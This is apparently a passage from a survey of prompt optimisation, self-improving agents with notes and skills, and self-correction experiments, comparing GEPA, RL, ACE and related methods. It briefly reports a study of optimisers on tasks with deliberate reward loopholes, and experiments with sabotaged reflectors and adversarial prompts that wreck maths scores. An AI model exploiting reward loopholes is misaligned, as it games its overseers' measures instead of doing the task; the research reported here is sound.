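| Task | Start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
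| IFBench (precise constraints on the output) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding the articles needed to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
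| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

The 2025 paper summarises this as a lead over GRPO of 6% on average and up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. In the conference version, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) give the lead in percentage points, with a maximum of 19, which matches HotpotQA in the table. Some other differences are tiny. GEPA's lead on LiveBench-Math is equivalent to less than one question. GRPO's lead on AIME is nine more correct answers in 150 attempts (30 problems tried five times each).

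The figure of 35 comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA used to find its best prompt. On this task, GRPO finished below the starting score. Over complete runs, GEPA still used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO.

The RL runs may have been a weak baseline. Each of the 500 training steps used four questions, with twelve attempts at each. For the programs with several prompts, Agrawal and colleagues trained a LoRA add-on and kept the original weights fixed. When they trained all the weights in a separate check on a simpler version of HoVer, GEPA's lead was similar. Their appendix is unclear about which method they used on the two maths tasks. LoRA probably wasn't the main weakness, since Thinking Machines found that even very small add-ons can match full training in RL.

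A more likely problem is that GRPO had few training questions. HotpotQA, IFBench and HoVer had 150 each, so 500 steps of four questions went through each set about 13 times. AIME had only 45, which were repeated about 44 times. Agrawal and colleagues tried several learning rates and other settings by hand, but a gain of one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts suggests that this training run was going badly. The result therefore doesn't establish the limit of what RL could do there.

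The two methods also received different information: GRPO got only a score, while GEPA got a score and an explanation. GEPA's two largest leads came on HotpotQA and HoVer, where the feedback listed the articles the program still had to find. Using such explanations is an advantage of learning from text, but the trial therefore compares two kinds of feedback as well as two kinds of learning. An RL run with a separate reward for each search would have been a closer match.

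The comparison with TextGrad, on GPT-4.1 mini, was more closely matched. Both optimisers rewrote text, and TextGrad received the same scores and written feedback as GEPA, except for feedback on individual prompts within a program, which it couldn't use. GEPA raised the average by 12.2 points and TextGrad by 6.1. MIPROv2, which chose its instructions and worked examples by their scores, raised it by 5.6. Prompts that GEPA had developed on Qwen3 8B could also be used unchanged on GPT-4.1 mini, which wouldn't have been possible with a weight update, and they raised its average by 9.0 points.

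### Why later trials favoured RL

Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA and RL on three tasks whose rewards contained deliberate loopholes. RL needed roughly 20 to 160 times more executor calls than GEPA to converge, which supports the claim that reading transcripts saves attempts. But on two of the tasks, no prompt fully matched the RL-trained model.

Tiwari and colleagues mainly study combining the two methods, but they also measured each one alone on Qwen3 8B. On CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's output, GEPA raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.2%, while RL raised it to 41.4%. On a hard version of HoVer, GEPA raised the score from 2.6% to 10.1%, while RL raised it to 19.7%. Agrawal is also one of the lead authors of this paper, so inexperience with GEPA is unlikely to explain its lower scores.

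The biggest difference from the original trial is how long RL ran. Tiwari and colleagues used 256 rollouts per step and compared the methods on CodeIO at step 1,100, after RL had used about 280,000 rollouts. That is almost twelve times as many as GRPO had in the original trial. Each step also covered 32 different problems instead of four. The two sets of results are compatible if prompt optimisation improves quickly and then levels off, while RL starts slowly and keeps improving. In that case, rewriting the prompt is the better choice for a developer who can run only a few thousand rollouts, but RL will often do better with hundreds of thousands.

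A weak prompt-writing model doesn't explain GEPA's losses to RL. In the original trial, an 8-billion-weight model wrote its own prompts and beat RL on most tasks. RL won when Tiwari and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write prompts, and when Biddulph and Carroll used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, all much stronger models. However, the models seemed reluctant to recommend exploiting the loopholes until Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked them to.

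Biddulph and Carroll suspect that GEPA explores less well because it makes so few changes. To test a remedy, they showed the optimiser answers from a model that RL had already trained on the task. This significantly raised the final reward in at least one environment, so some of the shortfall came from failing to find good instructions that existed. The rest may reflect skills that are hard to put into words or a search that was still too short, but these experiments can't separate the two. Some GEPA runs also made little progress, which lowered the averages, but even the best prompts fell short of RL in two environments.

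Rollout counts leave out the cost of reflection, but that cost is small. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 on GEPA for all six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, including the executor's calls. In the combined system that Tiwari and colleagues built, the optimiser's calls cost less than $10 per training run. Most of GEPA's rollouts go to validation. It learned from only 79 to 737 rollouts per task by the time it reached its best prompt, so a smaller validation set could lower its cost further. RL also has to calculate gradients for its rollouts, so each one takes more compute than a rollout that only produces text. However, a long prompt adds a little to the cost of every later call, while a weight update doesn't.

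The executors in these comparisons had between 8 and 30 billion weights. It is not known whether RL keeps its advantage on the largest models. Many developers who use those models couldn't train them with RL anyway, because they have no access to the weights.

### When a better prompt is hard to find

An optimiser can only improve a prompt if it can tell good prompts from bad ones. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, turned this into a formula. Suppose an optimiser tries N prompts on one question, with M attempts for each, and prompt n has a true success rate of pₙ. The measured success rates will differ from each other, with an expected variance of

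(N − 1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

where p̄ is the average of the true rates. The first term is luck, since a prompt can do well on a few attempts by chance. It shrinks as M grows. The second term is the real difference between the prompts, which is what the optimiser needs to detect.

In the sales example, suppose the line about refunds raises the success rate from 25% to 75%, and the optimiser tests the old and new prompts eight times each. Luck contributes about 0.012 to the variance, and the real difference contributes 0.0625, about five times as much. Now suppose two prompts for a hard maths problem have success rates of 40% and 44%. Luck contributes 0.0152, which is 38 times as much as the 0.0004 from the real difference. The optimiser would need about 300 attempts with each prompt just to make the two contributions equal.

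Gao and colleagues compared the real differences between 16 prompts with the effects of luck, using 128 answers from a small Qwen model to each question under each prompt. The real differences were larger than the effects of luck on training questions for IFBench, but smaller on AIME 2024. Consistent with this, when they trained a second model to write prompts, scores rose steadily on IFBench and stayed flat on AIME. GEPA also improved scores only on IFBench.

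Using more questions can make prompts harder to tell apart, because a prompt that helps with one AIME problem may hurt with another, and over a large set the gains and losses cancel. On IFBench, a prompt that helps with one question tends to help with others too. Gao and colleagues optimised a separate prompt for each of ten AIME problems, and scores improved most on the problems where the prompts really did differ in performance.

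Their method, p1, therefore throws away most of the data. It checks all 435 pairs of the 30 AIME problems and trains on the pair that best separates good prompts from bad. The resulting prompt also improved results on other reasoning benchmarks and on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) similarly found that changing the prompt made no difference on many benchmark questions. Removing those questions cut some of its training sets by up to half.

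Agrawal and colleagues' table doesn't show the same contrast between tasks. There, GEPA gained 1.7 points on IFBench and 4.7 on AIME. The AIME gain is only seven more correct answers in 150 attempts, and the executor was a different Qwen model, so this is weak evidence against Gao and colleagues' explanation. But it suggests that how much prompting helps on a task depends partly on the model.

It's also much easier to lower an AIME score by changing the prompt than to raise it. In a side experiment, Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for prompts that hurt performance but still described the task correctly. The most damaging one combined an instruction about how to format the answer with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. It cut GPT-5 mini's success rate on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%, because the model usually copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead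 of filling in its answer.

### Choosing what the optimiser reads

GEPA's optimiser normally reads three transcripts before each rewrite. A problem that affects one attempt in ten may not appear in any of them, and if it does, three transcripts are too few to show how common it is. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) gave all the transcripts to an ordinary coding agent and asked it to write better instructions. The agent could write programs to count things across the whole collection, then read the transcripts that looked most informative. In one case it found that 123 of the executor's 284 calls to a tool were exact duplicates.

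In 24 recorded runs, the agent made 816 tool calls, including 184 to calculate statistics and 510 to inspect individual attempts. It often alternated between the two. The agent did not test the instructions it wrote, so it needed no further rollouts, and each set of instructions cost about $1.60. SkillOpt, an optimiser that checks its edits on validation tasks, cost more than 22 times as much.

The executor was GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning switched off, and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the instructions for every method. These are the scores on held-out tasks, in per cent, when all the optimisers learned from the same small pool of tasks:

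| Benchmark | Start | Coding agent | GEPA | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulation) | 56.7 | 83.3 | 74.0 | 68.0 |
| Retail customer service | 32.5 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 38.3 |
| Telecom customer service | 19.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 | 25.8 |
| Spreadsheet editing | 39.3 | 51.3 | 60.7 | 38.7 |

The coding agent's average gain was 16.6 points, compared with 10.9 for GEPA and 5.3 for SkillOpt. SkillOpt started from a slightly higher score on ALFWorld, 58.7%, because it used a different agent program. The differences on retail tasks are much too small to distinguish from chance, since each test run had a standard error of about seven points.

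GEPA also had a very small budget of 120 scored attempts. It used all 50 tasks in the telecom pool for validation. By its usual procedure, scoring the starting prompt would take 50 attempts and each accepted rewrite at least 50 more, leaving room for only one new prompt. But doubling the budget on telecom returned exactly the same prompt, so more attempts wouldn't necessarily have helped there. When Singh and colleagues gave GEPA and SkillOpt separate validation tasks and unlimited access to the environment, the coding agent remained ahead on two of the four benchmarks.

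Singh and colleagues expect search to become more attractive as the budget grows. Their agent analyses attempts made with the old prompt, so it can't see how the executor would respond to a new instruction. Counting failures reduces the risk of basing a rule on a single odd one, but it can't show that the rule works. A sensible next step would be to have the agent write the instructions and then use some rollouts to test them.

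Another option is to keep GEPA's small minibatches but choose the examples more carefully. A GEPA rewrite can fix the three tasks that prompted it and still make the program worse on the full validation set. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026), in *AdaGEPA*, first filled the whole minibatch with tasks that the current prompt handled badly, which often produced better prompts early on but didn't reliably improve the final result. AdaGEPA therefore replaces at most one of the three examples with a task that targets a known weakness. If a customer-service prompt often misreads what users want, for instance, the replacement would be a dialogue that tests this.

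Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as the executor and GPT-5.1 as the optimiser. Across six benchmarks, AdaGEPA reached higher average validation scores than ordinary GEPA with the same number of rollouts. In their first study, the task was to track what users ask for in a dialogue. AdaGEPA's prompts after 560 rollouts did better on new dialogues than GEPA's after twice as many. Choosing the examples required no extra model calls because AdaGEPA reused scores it already had.

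Vassilyev and colleagues borrowed several techniques from gradient training. An instruction rewritten after each failure can swing back and forth, as weights do when each gradient step uses a single example. Averaging over a batch usually fixes this in training, so their system reflects on several tasks at once and attempts each one several times. It also retries tasks that it failed earlier, in case a new rule has overwritten an old lesson, and keeps a running record of its changes and the reasons for them. They tested five such techniques on tasks that involved using apps, researching questions on the web, and judging the quality of answers. The techniques improved on strong baselines, and those that made the reflection better helped most consistently. Which technique mattered most depended on the task, so a developer can't assume that the best one on someone else's benchmark will also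 be best for their own task.

### Training a model to write prompts

All these optimisers depend on how well a language model can write prompts, and RL can improve that skill. Singhal and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to read ten transcripts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and write a prompt for it. The reward was gpt-oss-20b's accuracy with the new prompt. For each benchmark, training took 12,800 attempts at writing a prompt, and gpt-oss-20b answered ten questions to score each valid attempt.

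On Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, gpt-oss-20b scored 51.6% with the trained model's prompts, 44.8% with prompts from GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% with prompts from Claude Opus 5. The latter two are both far larger than the trained model. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, the scores were 27.5%, 23.0% and 22.2%, in the same order. The trained model also beat GEPA and TextGrad on both benchmarks, although those optimisers used GPT-5.6 Sol and could choose their best prompt on a validation set. On PlanBench, a test of planning how to stack blocks, Claude Opus 5's prompts scored highest at 58.1%, followed by TextGrad's at 51.5%, GEPA's at 50.8% and the trained model's at 46.6%.

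So general ability doesn't guarantee good prompt-writing, and the two kinds of learning are less opposed than a head-to-head trial suggests. Here gradient training taught one model to write instructions for another, the executor, whose weights stayed fixed. The instructions remained readable, and they also helped models not involved in the training, including some from other companies.

Singhal and colleagues then tested whether the gains would build up if a model kept improving its own prompts. Each prompt-writing model saw new transcripts produced with its prompts, then revised the prompts once. Only the untrained Qwen model gained more than three points, and only on PlanBench, where its first prompts were weak.

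## Trials of agents that keep notes and skills

Prompt optimisers such as GEPA usually finish before anyone uses the prompt. An agent can also keep learning while it works, by saving notes or small programs and consulting them on later jobs. Whether the agent improves at all can depend on its rules for what to save, who judges whether a lesson is right, which entries it sees on a given job, and when to change or delete old ones.

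### Reflexion and Voyager

Two systems from 2023 became models for later work. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Cassano and colleagues let an agent retry tasks it had failed. Before each retry, a language model read the transcript and the result, then added a short account of what had gone wrong to the agent's context. The agent usually kept only one to three of these accounts. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, it solved 130 of 134 tasks after repeated tries. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 on its own.

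Retrying the same task is a weak test of lasting learning, though. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) points out that an agent that learns this way starts from nothing on the next task, even when an earlier lesson would apply. Retries are also often impossible. A chess opponent won't repeat the same moves, and a cook's mistake may use up the ingredients.

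*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that played the video game Minecraft and kept programs instead of comments. GPT-4 proposed a goal, wrote code to reach it, and revised the code when the game returned an error. When a separate call to GPT-4 judged that the code had worked, Voyager stored it in a library under a short description. For each new goal, it retrieved the five programs whose descriptions matched best, and new programs could call old ones. Voyager collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents, and its library still helped with new goals in a new world. The design is close to that of HACKER from 1973, except that a language model writes the procedures.

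### How a store of lessons collapses

Dynamic Cheatsheet, a 2025 system, keeps everything in one document, which is simpler than retrieving programs from a library. After each task, the model reviews its own answer, without needing an answer key, and updates the document's strategies and code snippets. It reads the document before the next task.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which the model rewrites the whole document at every step. Any lesson the model fails to copy is lost. If each rewrite kept a given lesson with 99% probability, about 55% of the original lessons would remain after 60 rewrites.

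The loss can also happen all at once. Zhang and colleagues ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, such as email and payments, that an agent operates by writing code. After 60 steps the document was 18,282 tokens long, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model replaced it with one of 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no document. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

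Storing each lesson separately is one way to avoid it. ReasoningBank, also from 2025, gives every lesson a title, a description and a short explanation. A model judges whether an attempt succeeded and extracts lessons from both successes and failures. The agent then retrieves the lessons that best match its new task.

### Itemised edits in Agentic Context Engineering

Zhang and colleagues built their own system, ACE, around itemised edits. It splits the work among three roles. The generator, or executor, attempts the task. The reflector reads the transcript and any feedback and extracts lessons, over several rounds if necessary. The curator turns these lessons into entries for a list called a playbook. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often the generator has marked it as helpful or harmful.

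The curator writes only the new entries, and ordinary program code adds them to the playbook. If the curator gives a careless answer, the agent may miss one lesson but keeps the others. To limit growth, the program also merges entries with nearly the same meaning. It can do this after every addition or wait until the playbook no longer fits in the context.

In the sales example, the line about refunds might have nine helpful marks and one harmful mark, which came from a question about how much money the company had refunded. The reflector could then propose an exception for questions about refunds themselves, and the curator could add it without changing anything else.

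In an ablation (a test that removes one part of a system), the agent averaged 53.3 on AppWorld's standard test without a playbook. ACE raised this to 56.9 when the model rewrote the whole playbook each time, and to 70.3 with itemised edits. Itemised edits therefore accounted for almost four-fifths of the total gain.

Averaged over the standard and harder tests, ACE raised the score from 42.4 to 59.4, compared with 46.4 for GEPA and 46.0 for filling the context with worked examples. When learning only during the test, ACE reached 56.1 and Dynamic Cheatsheet reached 51.9. ACE reached 59.5 when it had also learned from training tasks beforehand. DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles, so the gains didn't come from a stronger model teaching a weaker one. On a medical diagnosis benchmark, ACE raised accuracy from 75.2% to 90.2%, while GEPA reached 76.4%. On writing database queries, the two scored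 almost the same, at 52.9% and 52.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also sabotaged the reflector while ACE was learning to label terms in financial documents. When they told it to produce harmful lessons at every step, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.7%. With harmful lessons at one step in five, accuracy still rose to 76.1%, close to the 78.3% that ACE reached without sabotage. A playbook can apparently contain many bad entries and still help. However, accuracy on this task also fell when ACE learned during the test without the correct answers.

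ACE processed 39 million input tokens while learning AppWorld, compared with GEPA's 204 million, mainly because GEPA keeps testing new prompts on validation tasks. However, the ACE figure comes from a run with only one pass through the tasks, while the runs behind the main results allowed up to five. ACE's finished agent also reads about twice as much text per task, but providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which offsets most of the added cost.

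### Comparing a group of attempts in words

ACE usually learns from one attempt at a time. Cai, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, borrowed the groups of attempts from GRPO and replaced the numerical advantage with a written comparison. The weights stay fixed, and the system learns by editing a library of short lessons:

1. The model attempts each training problem several times with the current library in its prompt, and a verifier marks the answers.
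2. For every group with both right and wrong answers, the model summarises each attempt step by step. It notes errors and detours, and which lessons the attempt used.
3. The model compares the summaries, with the correct answer in view, and suggests lessons to add, change or delete.
4. At the end of the batch, the model reads all the suggestions together, merges those that overlap and updates the library. Each lesson may have at most 32 words and should describe a strategy, not a particular calculation.

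Like GRPO, the method skips groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, so it loses some of the benefit of reading transcripts.

Suppose a geometry problem asks for the length x of a segment that lies within a side of length 107, and the other conditions reduce to

(199 − x)² = 95²

This has two solutions, 104 and 294. Of five attempts, two answer 104 and three answer 294. GRPO would give each success an advantage of +1.22 and each failure −0.82, then adjust the weights. In the training-free version, the summaries show that all five attempts reached the same equation, but the failures chose a solution longer than the side itself. The model might suggest this lesson:

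> When an equation for a length has two solutions, reject any that does not fit within the given segment.

If the library already has a similar lesson, the update merges the new lesson into it. Cai and colleagues' finished maths library has 48 lessons. One is to "validate solutions lie within bounded regions or segments, not on extensions". The system puts all 48 into the prompt for every problem, so this one is included even when the problem has no geometry.

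The equation comes from a competition problem about two rectangles, which Cai and colleagues present as a success for the library. With the lessons in its prompt, the agent found both solutions, rejected 294 and answered 104. Without them, it answered about 106.9, which counted as wrong. The agent without lessons had drawn both rectangles on the same side of a line instead of on opposite sides, rather than choosing the wrong root of the same equation. Its answer satisfies every condition in the problem's wording, and none of the lessons in the example settles which side to use. So although the agent with lessons applied one of them, the example doesn't show that the lesson led to the correct answer.

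The average scores are better evidence. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, with a tool for running code, made three passes through 100 training problems with five attempts at each problem per pass, or 1,500 attempts in all, for about $18. Its average score rose from 80.0% to 82.7% on AIME 2024 and from 67.9% to 73.3% on AIME 2025. Each competition has only 30 problems, so even with 32 attempts at each problem, a few problems could account for much of the difference.

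Cai and colleagues also had the model write the same number of lessons without attempting any problems. With these, it scored 67.3% on AIME 2025, slightly worse than with no lessons. With lessons drawn from single attempts, it scored 69.3%, four points below the full method. The benefit therefore seems to come from comparing good and bad attempts.

The paper also reports that the method outperforms models with 32 billion weights that cost $10,000 or more to train with RL. Its final scores are higher, but it used DeepSeek's model, which has 671 billion weights and already beat all of those smaller models without any lessons. RL did better on models of similar size. Lessons raised Qwen3-32B from 29.1% to 33.5% on AIME 2024, while an RL method called ReTool raised the older Qwen2.5-32B from 29.6% to 67.0%.

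Written lessons do have an advantage when an agent changes subject. ReTool's training in maths lowered the Qwen model's score on a web-search benchmark from 31.9% to 18.3%. An agent with a library of maths lessons can avoid this problem by leaving the library out when it searches the web. Cai and colleagues built a separate library for web search, which raised DeepSeek's score from 63.2% to 67.8%. A smaller model, QwQ-32B, did slightly worse with its lessons, and Cai and colleagues suggest that the method needs a capable model. But the drop from 14 correct answers to 13 out of 51 is too small to be evidence either way.

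### Carrying lessons over to new tasks

The tests of ACE and its training-free rival used new tasks, so some of the lessons must have carried over, but the new tasks were similar to the old ones, with the same apps or the same style of maths problem. How far a lesson carries also depends on how generally the model words it. For example, one AppWorld prompt that Zhang and colleagues reproduce includes a rule to put files from March in a folder called Rome and those from April in one called Santorini, which may be right for one task but is useless for almost any other.

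Shalev and colleagues tested whether lessons carry over to new tasks by never letting the agent repeat a task while it was learning. In each turn, an executor got one try at each of three or five new tasks of the same type. A reflector then read the transcripts and rewrote the executor's prompt for the next turn. The executor and reflector were both Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. They mainly wanted to improve the reflector with RL, which worked on nearly all task types, but they also ran an untrained reflector as a baseline. The baseline's success rates are shown below in per cent. The first two task types come from ALFWorld, and the others from MiniHack, a collection of small grid-based games.

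| Task type | First prompt | Best prompt, 3 tasks per turn | Best prompt, 5 tasks per turn | Best of ten by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object and put it away | 13.3 | 42.4 | 38.8 | 19.9 |
| Find two objects and put them away | 27.7 | 34.6 | 28.3 | 37.7 |
| Cross a dark room | 35.0 | 48.4 | 42.8 | 46.1 |
| Read an item | 29.1 | 34.7 | 32.2 | 39.0 |
| Put on an item | 24.8 | 26.6 | 22.8 | 32.8 |
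| Zap a wand | 10.4 | 18.8 | 23.1 | 19.3 |

The best prompts score higher than the first prompt almost everywhere. But Shalev and colleagues chose the best of each run's ten prompts by its score on the same tasks they used for the final result, which favours prompts that scored well by chance. If ten prompts are equally good and their measured scores vary at random, the highest score will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above their true level. The last column adds this amount to the first prompt's score, using the standard deviation between runs of that prompt.

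By this rough standard, only the cooling task shows a clear improvement at both batch sizes. On several others, even the best rewrite scored lower than expected from luck alone, which suggests that many of the rewrites made the prompt worse. The untrained reflector did worse on five of the six task types with the larger batch of five tasks per turn, perhaps because a model this small can't analyse that many transcripts at once.

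It also matters whether a model assesses an attempt before or after learning how it ended. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop, to estimate before every action how much of the task they had completed. This lowered a DeepSeek model's success rate from 57.4% to 53.5% and GPT-5.1's from 42.8% to 36.3%. One agent estimated that it was 80% finished because it mistook an available colour for one it had selected.

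Ma and colleagues then had each model annotate finished attempts from a separate training set, whose outcomes it knew. With these annotated attempts as examples, the success rates on new tasks rose to 59.6% and 47.3%. When they replaced the annotations with random percentages and made-up reasons, the rates were 57.8% and 45.3%. The hindsight annotations added about two percentage points for each model, and the rest of the gain came from seeing the old attempts.

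### What coding agents store

Many programmers already use agents that keep information between sessions. Anthropic's Claude Code reads a context file called CLAUDE.md from the project's folder, and OpenAI's Codex reads one called AGENTS.md. The file typically describes how the code is organised, how to build and test it, and which conventions to follow. Developers can write it themselves or have the agent generate it with a built-in command, usually /init. When the agent generates the file, it summarises the existing code and may not have attempted any work on it.

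A skill holds instructions for a particular kind of job. In Anthropic's format, each skill is a folder with a SKILL.md file that contains a name, a one-line description and the instructions. The folder can also include scripts, templates and reference documents. An agent uses the descriptions to find relevant skills and opens the full instructions only when it needs them, so it may overlook a useful skill if the description is vague.

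Context files and skills have spread quickly. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public code repositories with context files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected about two million skills, up from 37,000 in January 2026, though the total may include copies from different sources. These figures show that people find skills and context files worth writing, or at least easy to generate, but not whether agents work better with them.

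### Tests of skills and context files

Li and colleagues measured the benefit of skills on 87 tasks, from analysing scientific data to detecting network intrusions. They tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with and without expert-selected skills. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. Contributors had to draw on existing expertise and leave out answers to the test tasks, so the gain shows that agents can use good written procedures.

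Agents were much worse at writing such procedures for themselves. In another test, an agent read the task and its files, then wrote skills without solving the task. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills. Its success rate was lower than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Code with Opus 4.7, 11.3 for Codex with GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, with Gemini 3.1 Pro. An earlier release of the benchmark found an average loss of only 1.3 points, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills.

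Li and colleagues read some of the transcripts to find out why. In one, a skill the agent had written for calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan wrongly stated that the measurements were in millimetres, and the next agent followed it to an answer that was off by a factor of a thousand. (Li and colleagues later changed the task's test to accept the millimetre reading as well.) In another, writing the skill used up the time for the task. But in 10 of the 12 transcripts they examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills, so bad advice probably explains only part of the decline on those two.

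Context files had less effect. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four coding agents on 300 established programming tasks and 138 new ones from 12 less familiar projects. Agent-generated files lowered success by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second, while files from the projects' developers raised it by 2.4 points on the second. None of these changes was statistically significant. But the generated files raised costs by 20% to 23%, because the agents ran more tests, read more files and reasoned for longer.

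The agents did respond to the files. They used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. But overviews of the project didn't help them reach the relevant code any sooner, probably because the agents could already find it by searching. All the projects were in Python, which models handle well, and passing tests is a narrow measure. A team that writes down its naming rules may get code it likes better even if the success rate stays the same. The effect on cost is also uncertain, since *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) describes another study in which Codex agents worked more efficiently with context files.

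It's also unclear how much an agent should store. Zhang and colleagues argue that language models benefit from long, detailed playbooks and that summarising removes what makes them useful. In *SkillsBench*, however, tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained only 10. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained almost nothing. These comparisons are between different tasks, so length may not have been the cause. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites work on larger skill libraries in which agents failed both because of the extra text and because they chose the wrong skill. ACE's own tests give little support for very long playbooks, since a 10,000-token limit worked as well as a 100,000-token limit on the financial labelling task.

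The new information in the text probably matters more than its length. The most useful skills in *SkillsBench* supplied things a model would struggle to guess, such as working scripts, quirks of a data source or the exact format of an output file. Gains were smallest in maths and software engineering, where models already know most of the standard procedures. An agent that writes a skill or context file before attempting any work can add little that it couldn't work out again later. Cai and colleagues' results suggest that attempting the work first would help, but the agents had no chance to do so before writing their skills or context files.

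## Experiments that remove outside feedback

Most of the systems that improved in these trials had a verifier that identified failed attempts, so it is unclear whether their reflection contributed anything beyond the verifier's feedback. To test this, researchers run the same loop with true feedback, with only the model's own judgement, and with no feedback.

Most of these experiments follow one answer through one session, so the model doesn't learn anything that lasts. But a deliberate learner also needs to judge its own answers. If the sales assistant can't tell whether its March figure is right, it can't tell which lesson to write down. Performance with true feedback also sets an upper limit on performance without it. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small models, argues that a model that can't improve with access to the correct answers won't improve without them.

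### When the answer key decides when to stop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reported that models could improve their answers without outside feedback. The same model writes an answer, then comments on it and rewrites it up to four times, with all its earlier drafts and comments in the context. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. For example, the share of programs that GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%.

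On that task, most of the improvement came from the criticism. ChatGPT sped up 23.9% of the programs at the first attempt, 24.8% when it rewrote its code without criticizing it first, and 27.5% when it wrote specific criticism before rewriting.

The exception was maths, where ChatGPT's score rose only from 74.8% to 75.0%. The gain was small because ChatGPT said everything looked good on 94% of the problems, even though a quarter of its answers were wrong. When an outside source pointed out the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than five points.

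Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, then tested the effect of the answer key directly. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and tried again, for at most two rounds. In one version, the key stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. These are the final scores in per cent on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge:

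| Model and task | First answer | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The answer key can only raise the score, because it prevents the model from changing a right answer. On CommonSenseQA, guessing would have worked almost as well. Each question has five options, so a guess has a one in four chance of being right after one wrong answer and a one in three chance after two. Together the two guesses would correct half the errors and raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers.

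Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse, partly because the prompt told it to find problems with its answer and so implied that there were some. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer instead, its GSM8K score fell only from 91.5% to 91.0% after two rounds. Llama-2's score still fell from 62.0% to 41.5% with the same wording, so neither model benefited from reviewing its own reasoning.

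### Weak first prompts

An unclear first prompt explains some of Self-Refine's gains on other tasks. One task was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and self-refinement raised ChatGPT's coverage of them from 44% to 67%. The first prompt didn't clearly state that the model had to use all the concepts, but in the feedback step, the model had to identify the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, a newer version of ChatGPT covered 81.8% of the concepts at the first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

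Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues found similar problems across the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024). They called an experiment unrealistic if it used information that nobody would have in practice, as Reflexion did when it compared its answers with the correct ones. They called it unfair if the model had a worse prompt or fewer tools for its first answer than for the correction. For example, a system that searches the web only when it revises might have done as well by searching before it answered.

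One survey found no study in which prompting alone reliably improved a model's best first answers on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check. For instance, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Reliable outside tools, such as a program that runs the model's code, also helped. So did training models to give feedback, though many of those studies used more than 100,000 training examples.

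The models were much better at using feedback than at producing it. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures and attributed 94% of them to the feedback, which had either mislocated the error or suggested a bad fix. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2024) reports that models could repair a chain of reasoning once told where the mistake was. A small classifier trained on other subjects found the mistakes better than a prompted large model did.

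### The gap between checking and producing

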